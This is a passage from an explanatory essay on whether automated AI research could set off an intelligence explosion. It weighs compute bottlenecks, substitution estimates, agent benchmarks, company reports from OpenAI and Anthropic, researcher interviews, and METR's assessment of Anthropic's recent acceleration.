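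Artificial researchers also run on chips, so their thinking competes with experiments for hardware. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 report from OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. They don't know what share of research spending goes to this inference, so it may still be small. But OpenAI evidently thought the extra machine labour was worth using chips that could have run experiments.

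### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If a share $p$ of the work goes $s$ times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a research project takes ten days, nine for thinking and programming and one for an experiment. If AI does the thinking and programming ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 days, a speed-up of 5.3. If AI does them a hundred times faster, the project takes 1.09 days, a speed-up of 9.2. However fast the thinking and programming become, the experiment still takes a day, so the project can never go more than ten times faster. If the experiment takes five of the ten days, the project can never go more than twice as fast.

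The law assumes that the experiment stays the same. Researchers with far more time to think might design a shorter experiment, or work out the answer without one. They could also start other projects while they wait, although those projects would need chips too. The speed-up therefore depends on how far thinking can replace experiments.

### The elasticity of substitution

Economists call two inputs complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other, as with lorries and drivers, and substitutes if one can largely replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by $\sigma$ per cent.

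A standard formula combines the two inputs into total research effort, $F$:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

$K$ is experiment compute, $L$ is research labour, and $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. When $\sigma$ is 1, the formula becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$. The table shows how much research effort rises as labour grows, assuming compute stays fixed and the two have equal weights.

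| $\sigma$ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | None |

Amdahl's law is the case where $\sigma$ is 0.5. Equal weights give the twofold limit for the project that spends half its time on the experiment, and a weight of 0.1 on compute gives the tenfold limit.

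*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, derives the conditions for a software intelligence explosion when compute is fixed. If $\sigma$ is above 1, fixed compute doesn't change the condition, which is that $r$ exceeds 1. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the condition becomes $r(1-\gamma) > 1$. With equal weights, $r$ would then have to exceed 2, which is more than any of the central estimates. If $\sigma$ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so unlimited acceleration would require each discovery to make the next so much easier that a fixed human staff could eventually cause an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

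These conditions are about growth that never stops accelerating. At $\sigma = 0.9$, compute must eventually become a bottleneck, but research effort could rise a lot before then. That could be enough for the weaker kind of explosion, in which years of progress happen in months.

The ceiling also depends on the starting point. The equal weights describe a company whose labour and compute are roughly in balance. They don't fit a company with all of today's chips but only one slow researcher, because the row for $\sigma = 0.5$ would then imply that a million brilliant colleagues could at most double its progress, which is absurd. If today's companies have more chips than their researchers can use well, extra thinking will help more than the table shows, and if they are already short of chips, it will help less.

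### Two opposite estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate $\sigma$ from 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. Compute and labour are substitutes if companies responded by buying so much more compute that its share of their spending rose, and complements if its share fell.

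No complete public data exist for this calculation. The authors took staff numbers from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from sales or operations staff. They took some wages from company accounts and estimated the rest from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. For compute prices, they used the rental price of the chips each company was probably using. Their roughest estimate was for research compute, which they assumed was always a third of training compute because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024.

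Their first version measures research compute by its raw amount. They estimated $\sigma$ at 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. On this estimate, a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent a software intelligence explosion.

In the second version, researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, so the relevant measure is how many such experiments a company can afford. Training runs grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive even while chips became cheaper. The estimate of $\sigma$ was −0.10, which is below the minimum of zero that the model allows but statistically indistinguishable from it. At zero, extra thinking adds nothing unless the number of experiments rises too.

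Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu assumed a fixed ratio of research to training compute, which in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they say this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio they chose may also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed one to three. The two sources may define research differently, and a wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

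The first estimate also has problems. If only raw compute mattered, accounting for the size of training runs should have made no difference, yet it changed the answer completely. And when the authors calculated compute prices in another way, $\sigma$ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but a value above 1 implies substitutes and a value below 1 implies complements, though 0.89 is not statistically significantly below 1.

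The study is more useful for showing what the disagreement depends on. More thinking can probably make up for much of a shortage of chips if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, but probably not if experiments must grow with the largest models.

### Improvements that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, provide some evidence for the second possibility. When they tested innovations one at a time in a small transformer, most saved less than half the compute. Together with the switch to the transformer itself, the innovations made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the gains partly overlapped.

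The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older kind of network that transformers replaced, at different sizes. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the computing budget of a typical notable model in 2023, well below that of the largest models, gives a factor of 352. In the revised version of the paper, all the innovations together account for a 3,360-fold gain at that scale, down from nearly 7,000-fold in the earlier version. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data make up 88 per cent of the revised gain on a logarithmic scale.

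Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show why this matters when chips are fixed. Economists usually treat a model's capability, $C$, as algorithmic efficiency, $A$, multiplied by training compute, $T$. Suppose instead that

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Here better algorithms help only as far as there is enough compute to use them. If researchers already have algorithms good enough for computers far larger than today's, $A$ exceeds $T$ and capability $C$ equals $T^2$. An economist who used the usual formula would divide $C$ by $T$, get $T$, and conclude that algorithms had been improving as fast as compute was growing, even if nobody had discovered anything new. This apparent progress would stop as soon as companies stopped adding chips.

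Real progress is surely less extreme, since transformers are better than LSTMs at every size the researchers tested. But Gundlach and colleagues add that scale-dependent ideas are harder to discover. Such an idea may look unimpressive or even harmful in a small experiment, and a company with few spare chips may never test it on a large model.

Their own method partly addresses this worry. They detected the transformer's growing advantage by comparing trends across networks of several sizes, all with fewer than 30 million weights. The factor of 352 is reliable only if such trends predict results at much larger scales, and if they do, automated researchers could use the same method to find scale-dependent ideas with little computing power. However, the researchers knew in advance which design would do better, and finding a comparable advance among thousands of candidates would be harder. They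 also studied only the first stage of training and nothing after 2023, so they didn't test reinforcement learning or harnesses, which have produced much of the recent progress.

### Getting more from each experiment

Better researchers waste fewer experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how much computing this can save. They gave AI models eight research problems, such as selecting training data or training a small language model. Each model decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI system wrote the code in every case. The model could use one GPU, the type of chip AI companies use for training, for up to 40 hours. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human result as the standard.

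Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, matched the experts with 2.3 times less computing power (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). On this measure, the best models had doubled their efficiency every three months since December 2025.

The result also exposes a gap in the $\sigma$ model, which treats better researchers as more researchers. Better judgement works like extra compute, because it gets more out of each hour on a chip. So even if thinking and experiments were perfect complements, the feedback loop could continue as long as each generation of AI chose its experiments better than the last. These gains must have a limit. If nine in ten experiments are currently wasted, for example, perfect judgement could get at most ten times as much out of the same compute.

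The same study also found that the quality of the models' final results, when they used all the available computing power, doubled only about every 15 months, and that this pace did not increase. Models are therefore getting faster at reaching results that experts can reach, but are progressing more slowly beyond that. None of the 540 AI solutions that the researchers classified contained a genuinely new component, though neither did any of the experts' solutions. When two models had to work on four problems without being told how the researchers would score their solutions, their efficiency fell by roughly half, but with so few problems, that drop could be due to chance.

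Jaffe and Sherburn also made one model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments. It then needed 1.38 times less computing to reach the same results, but the total cost rose by 53 per cent. The interval for the 1.38 figure runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the model may not have needed less computing. This is the most direct test of whether more thinking can replace experiments, and it suggests that thinking might replace them to a small extent. Better thinking seems to help more than longer thinking. A model that could accurately predict an experiment's result wouldn't need to run it. When the researchers asked models to make such predictions, the newest model's accuracy was about halfway between that of a naive guess and the best that random variation allows.

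Compute may not be the limit yet for weaker systems. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, much faster chips for eight research tasks. An automated reviewer's average score for the resulting papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, which the paper attributes to poor experiment design. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, once systems design experiments well enough to benefit from faster chips.

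Researchers can also run smaller experiments. If they can reliably extrapolate from models a thousandth of the frontier size, they can run a thousand experiments with the computing power needed for one at full size. Whitfill and Wu include this in their second version but assume that AI won't extrapolate any better than people do. If AI keeps improving at extrapolation, the number of useful experiments can grow without new chips. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and that more research might improve the methods. They also accept that small experiments may not help much in predicting what works at ever larger scales.

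More efficient code also lets the same chips run more experiments. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose discoveries cut the training time of a language model by 1 per cent. Such gains are tightly limited. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if code already uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. They expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others. If training has two equally expensive steps and AI improves only one, the total cost can fall by half at most, and growth will speed up briefly and then stall.

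Defenders of the hypothesis also object to using estimates of $\sigma$ from the rest of the economy. Studies of whole industries often find that machines and workers are complements, but they cover modest changes in wages and prices, and workers who can't be copied or sped up a hundredfold. Thinking twice as fast won't double what a factory worker gets out of a lathe, but a researcher who thinks twice as well may need half as many experiments. These differences are a good reason to distrust the borrowed estimates, but they don't show that $\sigma$ is above 1 in AI research. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the recent doubling of progress at Anthropic counts against the strongest bottleneck views, but not against a compute limit that slows progress later.

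### Chip factories, power and real-world data

A company that runs short of compute for experiments can first divert some from serving customers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in 2025, and ten of them raised this trade-off. One thought $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. But a company can make this switch only once, and it gives up revenue that could have paid for more chips.

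In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops: AI can improve software, improve chip technology or increase chip production. Even if a shortage of chips stopped the software loop, the other two could continue.

The world's AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. At that rate it increases tenfold in about two years and a thousandfold in about six. So even if extra thinking were useless without extra experiments, AI research could keep expanding very quickly. But for progress to keep accelerating, the growth of computing power would have to accelerate too.

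It might do so if better AI brought in more money for chips. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors pay for most of their spending, so this loop depends on what investors expect as well as what customers buy. Spending can't keep growing several-fold a year for long in an economy that grows by a few per cent, unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Local opposition is another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

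Most of these limits would slow an explosion without preventing one. If AI and robots eventually did most of the work of building chip factories and power stations, each round of construction could provide the means for a larger one. The pace would then depend on how long each round took. If new factories took two years to build, governments would have far more time to react than in a software intelligence explosion. This cycle would end when it needed something that more construction can't provide, such as suitable land, raw materials or a way to get rid of waste heat, though a law against new data centres could end it much sooner.

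The need for real-world data is a different kind of limit, because many processes take a fixed amount of time. AI could design a thousand drugs in a day and might organise their trials in parallel, but nobody can observe five-year survival rates in less than five years. AI research mostly avoids this problem, so a shortage of real-world data is more likely to make an explosion uneven than to stop it. Software and mathematics could advance quickly while the length of clinical trials held medicine back.

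### Experiments on compute and labour

Whitfill and Wu plan to replace their historical estimates with randomised trials. An AI company could randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute, then measure how much each team improved a model. Cunningham and colleagues propose the same thing but warn that it would be expensive. Companies could save money by varying the number of AI agents instead of human staff. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

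Doubling labour alone would reveal little about $\sigma$, however. In the formula with equal weights, doing so raises research effort by 33 per cent if $\sigma$ is 0.5, 41 per cent if it is 1 and 46 per cent if it is 2. No survey could tell these apart, and a trial would need a great many teams to do so. With a hundred times as much labour, effort would rise 2-fold, 10-fold or 30-fold respectively. Companies can test an increase that large by running more AI agents, though they can't hire that many people for a trial.

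A first test would need only four groups of teams: one with the usual resources, one with more agents, one with more chips for experiments, and one with more of both.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| More agents help nearly as much as more of both | Thinking can replace experiments over this range, so fixed chips wouldn't yet hold back an explosion |
| More chips help nearly as much as more of both | The company is already short of compute, and automation alone would add little |
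| Neither helps much alone, but both together do | Labour and compute are strong complements, and a software explosion would soon stall |
| Each helps a good deal alone, and both together help much more | $\sigma$ is probably near 1, so the outcome depends on $r$ and on the weight of compute |

A second trial could test whether experiments must get larger as the largest models do. Some teams would run all their experiments on small models, and others would spend the same total compute on a few large ones. The company would then train a frontier-sized model with each team's best method. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate would become more believable if the methods from the small experiments did as well as the others, and their second estimate would become more believable if those methods did much worse.

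The company could repeat this trial with each new generation of AI researchers. If newer models could extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments, the same chips would support more useful research every year. If newer models did no better than earlier ones, the company would have to buy more chips to keep its progress from slowing.

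## Whether AI research can be automated without full general intelligence

All of these trials would need AI systems good enough to act as researchers. An intelligence explosion need not wait for human-level general intelligence if machines can master AI research while they remain worse than people at most other work, as chess programs mastered chess. In that case, sceptics who expect general intelligence to take decades would be wrong to conclude, as they often do, that an intelligence explosion must take as long. Whether machines can do this depends on which abilities AI research requires.

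### AI research compared with mathematics

Patel thinks AI research is much like mathematics, the subject in which models have improved most. In a passage quoted on Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion, he argues that wherever developers can check answers and let models practice thousands of times, models have gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. He says AI research "has those same verifiable properties", so he expects models to master it too, even if they still do other things badly.

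FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath problem set, shows how fast such a change can be. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 98 per cent. The scores are not exactly comparable, because between the two tests Epoch dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems. But even if errors had made 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems unsolvable, the best model at launch would have solved only about 9 per cent of the rest.

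Current models still write poorly and can't edit Patel's videos, so they evidently made this jump without general competence. Ord has objected that proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and in an essay that Patel quotes, he says he sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel answers that an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, without either ability.

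He also thinks these abilities matter less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a new concept can be worth more to them than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies want better models, and they will use a training method even if nobody can explain why it works. A machine that tests thousands of small variations would therefore be more useful to an AI company than to a mathematics department.

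This is a good point about theory, but the comparison is weaker on how much a model can practise. A computer can check most proofs with little compute, so a model can practise on huge numbers of them. Testing a new pretraining method at full size takes thousands of chips for weeks, and no company can afford thousands of attempts. Models can practise on small experiments instead, so Patel's comparison depends on how well small experiments predict large ones, the same issue that made Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ.

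Skill in mathematics also carries over imperfectly to other subjects. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record ECI score of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The gap between Astra's two scores is small, but there may be a larger gap between these subjects and others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration since 2024 on measures dominated by mathematics and programming, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

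Some people who doubt that models are close to general intelligence still accept Patel's narrower claim. *An AI skeptic's case for recursive self-improvement* grants that models lack a long-term memory that develops with experience, but doesn't treat this as an obstacle to improving AI. The essay adds that nobody knows how far or how fast the improvement would go. Clark (2026) goes further in *Import AI 455*, where he says he reluctantly believes that AI research will be automated from end to end.

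### Does AI research need taste?

Research taste is judgement about which questions are worth asking, which experiments to run and which surprising results to believe. A sceptic can argue that this amounts to general intelligence. Someone choosing a research direction has little data, no agreed measure of success and a problem that nobody has solved. Coping with such situations is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. On this view, if AI research requires research taste, any machine that can take over AI research will already have general intelligence, so Patel's short cut would not make general intelligence easier to reach.

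Of the 25 AI researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 15 made a similar distinction between having good ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of the 25 thought that models could easily produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part was telling good ones from bad. A PhD student pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, whereas a model tends to learn what is typical of its training data.

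Poor research taste matters more when experiments take more time and computing power. Suppose that one in ten of a good researcher's ideas works, but only one in fifty of a machine's. The machine then needs five times as many experiments for each discovery. That hardly matters if an experiment takes a minute on one chip. But if it takes a month on ten thousand chips, an AI company can't run enough experiments to make up for the machine's poor taste, however many copies of the machine it runs. Models can also practise this kind of research least, because each attempt takes so long and uses so many chips.

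Models may be able to learn research taste. AI companies have records of many experiments, including failures, and could train a model to predict which would succeed. Jaffe and Sherburn's newest model could already predict results moderately well. But their experiments took hours, and each problem came with a score. It can take years to find out whether a whole line of research was worth pursuing, so companies have far fewer examples of that kind of judgement.

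A company could also leave the choices to people. If a few researchers with good taste can direct thousands of agents, research could speed up a lot even if no machine has taste. Years of progress might then fit into months, but progress couldn't keep accelerating because, by Amdahl's law, the time people spent choosing would limit the pace.

### Agents on real research projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two projects for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The projects were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the projects' original authors rejected both results. When the researchers repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

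This fits the view that machines are worse at judgement than at execution, especially since people had already chosen the questions. But two projects are a small sample. The judges had also answered the same questions themselves, which may have made them strict, and NeurIPS rejects most of the papers people submit.

METR tried a problem with a much clearer measure of success, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024, in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement takes a person about 16 hours and costs about $2,500. It then let six AI models work on a version that the volunteers had already heavily optimised, with up to $10,000 per attempt for computing and running costs.

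METR found that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 per cent faster, and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. At METR's estimated price, $10,000 of human work would have made it about 4 per cent faster. Agents were better value than humans on small budgets, but even the best lost that advantage at about $3,300, the price of roughly 22 hours of human work. The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but that many were not very original.

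These results count against Patel's view. The speedrun offers the clear feedback he describes, yet the agents fell behind people once they had found the easy improvements. But METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and Jaffe and Sherburn's results suggest that newer models have overtaken the ones it tested.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

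OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that between March and October the rate at which agents succeeded on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. An intern who finished only a third of the longer tasks unaided would need a lot of supervision, so the September claim depends heavily on the human direction that OpenAI's definition allows.

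The success rate varied more with the kind of work than with its length. The table combines the rates in OpenAI's summary with two more from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the update.

| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
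| Building environments in which models train or take tests | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models and serve them to users | 25% |

These figures do not fit a simple split between execution, which machines do well, and taste, which they lack. Engineers can easily test whether code for serving a model works and how fast it runs, yet agents usually failed to write it. The rate for building environments is a problem for Patel's expectation that automated engineers will build tens of thousands of times more environments than exist now. But the tasks may have differed in length as well as in kind. OpenAI also warns that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved.

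OpenAI's researchers said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had come mostly from people. According to the Russian report, those in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas. Some in pretraining had developed solutions with Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Staff also thought they were still better than agents at choosing research directions, though a pretraining specialist was not at all sure this would last. People may remember their own ideas better than a machine's, but the agents' supporters would probably have mentioned any major idea an agent had come up with alone.

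Anthropic estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. Patel reports that this share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to more than 26 per cent in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, so the figure needs an independent check. If the share referred to working time and Claude did its part instantly, research would still go only about 1.35 times faster.

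A better sign of full automation would be the share of research done by AI rising towards 100 per cent without stalling on work that only people can do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR heard, while assessing Anthropic, that research there still advanced mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous work. METR also saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

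GPT-6.2 Astra shows how uneven the abilities of such a system can be. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. He writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the same model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. If he is right, ability at AI research can improve without a matching improvement in ordinary understanding, as Patel's argument requires. But a model that misreads its users may also do badly with a vague research goal.

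### Benchmark tasks and working tasks

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports METR's latest evaluations of public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the results, partly from a report by the news site The Information. The best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But no model did as well as people on work that required judgement and had no checkable answer.

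The full title of METR's post adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR can measure a model's time horizon only if some of the test tasks are too hard for the model. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the older set, so METR's 12-hour estimate had a range of 5 to 66 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks, but it relies on estimates of how long they would take people.

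Lee also describes a problem that longer benchmark tasks won't solve. Unlike these tasks, real work often involves changing goals and other people. Sometimes nobody is sure what needs doing, or whether someone has done it well.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in a research organisation. He calculates from company figures that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart and the models' ECI scores are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times longer.

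Part of this gap may come from how people time the tasks. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist in the field could be up to ten times faster. Naam points out that this wouldn't explain the whole difference, but a tenfold correction would leave gaps of only 3.3 and 4.1 times, which would close in six or seven months on METR's latest trend. At that rate, even the full gaps would take only about a year and a half to close.

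Naam denies that performance on real tasks is growing that fast, and the growth rate matters more than the size of the gap. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gives some evidence against him. According to emptysqua.re's review, METR rated tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether mistakes were irreversible, and AI improved at similar rates on messy and neat tasks. But the models did much worse on the messy ones, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that none succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half. Those models are now old, so their rate of improvement may be a poor guide to the current rate.

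OpenAI's results suggest that how fast task length grows depends on the success rate required. In March, agents completed 23 per cent of tasks lasting two to four hours. By October, they completed 35 per cent of tasks lasting four to eight hours, about 11 percentage points less than for tasks half as long. If the success rate fell by another 11 points for tasks lasting eight to sixteen hours, agents would have completed about 24 per cent of them. At a success rate of roughly 23 per cent, task length would then have quadrupled in seven months, which is about as fast as METR's trend. The figure for the longest tasks is an extrapolation, and the mix of tasks may have changed, but the slow growth Naam found may be partly due to his choice of an 80 per cent standard.

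The figures also cast doubt on length as a measure of difficulty. If agents failed at a constant rate per minute, an 80 per cent chance of completing 16 minutes of work would mean only about an 8 per cent chance of completing three hours. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of three-hour tasks. Many of their failures, then, are probably on tasks, long or short, that they can't do at all. If so, trying again won't help much, and agents will become reliable only when developers fix those weaknesses.

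### Interviews with AI researchers

AI researchers disagree about whether they are close to being replaced. Field and colleagues invited 182 of them to interviews in August and September 2025, and 25 accepted. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two were at nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewers asked whether AI would automate AI research, what might prevent it, what evidence would change the researchers' minds, what risks it would pose, and how companies and governments should respond.

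Seventeen of the 25 participants described a similar path, in which models become very good at programming and then gradually take over the rest of AI research. Those at frontier companies mostly thought steady improvements would be enough. Academics more often thought it would take fundamental breakthroughs. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce a groundbreaking idea, but a professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. Only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, though 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

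Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections to AI progress fail. Sceptics pointed out that AI companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate, and company researchers acknowledged that firm believers are more likely to take jobs there. The sample was small and not random, and Field and colleagues used Claude to sort some answers into categories. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

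Some participants expected progress towards systems that could carry out research projects of 40 hours or more on their own, and one guessed that a 40-hour time horizon might be five doublings away. METR's latest figure shows that models have since reached a time horizon of about 40 hours, or a working week. But OpenAI's agents still fail at most research tasks that take a person four to eight hours, so the time horizon has been a poor guide to when agents can run whole projects.

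### A test on long projects without human direction

A convincing test would give agents a vague goal and leave them alone for several months. For example, a company might ask them to find out why its models handle long documents badly and fix the problem. The agents would have to decide what to measure, drop ideas that weren't working and recognise when they had finished. Human teams with the same chips would work on the same problems, and judges would compare the results without knowing who produced them. The company would also train a large model with each group's method, because judges can be wrong.

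If agents matched the human teams on most of twenty such projects but still couldn't do ordinary office jobs, AI research would not require full general intelligence. If they succeeded only after learning to do those jobs, the sceptics would be right that the two thresholds are the same, and an explosion would have to wait for general intelligence. If they kept failing at these projects but did well on ones that people had planned, companies would still need people with research taste.

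A cheaper trial could separately test taste in choosing research projects. Agents would carry out two sets of short projects, one chosen by experienced researchers and the other by agents. If judges found both sets of results equally useful, human choice would be adding little. If they found the results of the researchers' choices much more useful, human judgement would remain a bottleneck even after agents could do all the engineering.

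Neither trial would reveal much about ideas whose value takes years to become clear. Patel suggests seeing how quickly a model trained only on text from before 1700 could arrive at general relativity. There is probably too little text from that period to train a capable model, but a developer could train one on text written through 2022 and ask it for ways to make language models reason better. OpenAI publicly demonstrated a successful method in 2024, so the developer would already know one good answer and could judge the model's ideas within months.

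## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

AI systems that can't run a research project alone may still greatly speed up the people who do. If so, the feedback loop is already at work, and AI companies should be improving their models faster than before. The best evidence comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Anthropic has kept most of that evidence secret, and people who accept the speedup still disagree about its cause and whether the pace will keep rising.

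### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* a week later. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient training had become, training compute, headcount, lines of code, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

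The main measurement METR could publish uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Kelvin Chan and Kaitlyn Huamani of the Associated Press quote METR as saying that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

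METR's overall judgement, which also draws on the secret evidence, is that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may have sped up less. Most of the METR team, but not all, accepted the doubling.

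Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". The argument is reasonable, but outsiders still have to take METR's word for the most important steps. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

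### A lasting change or a single jump?

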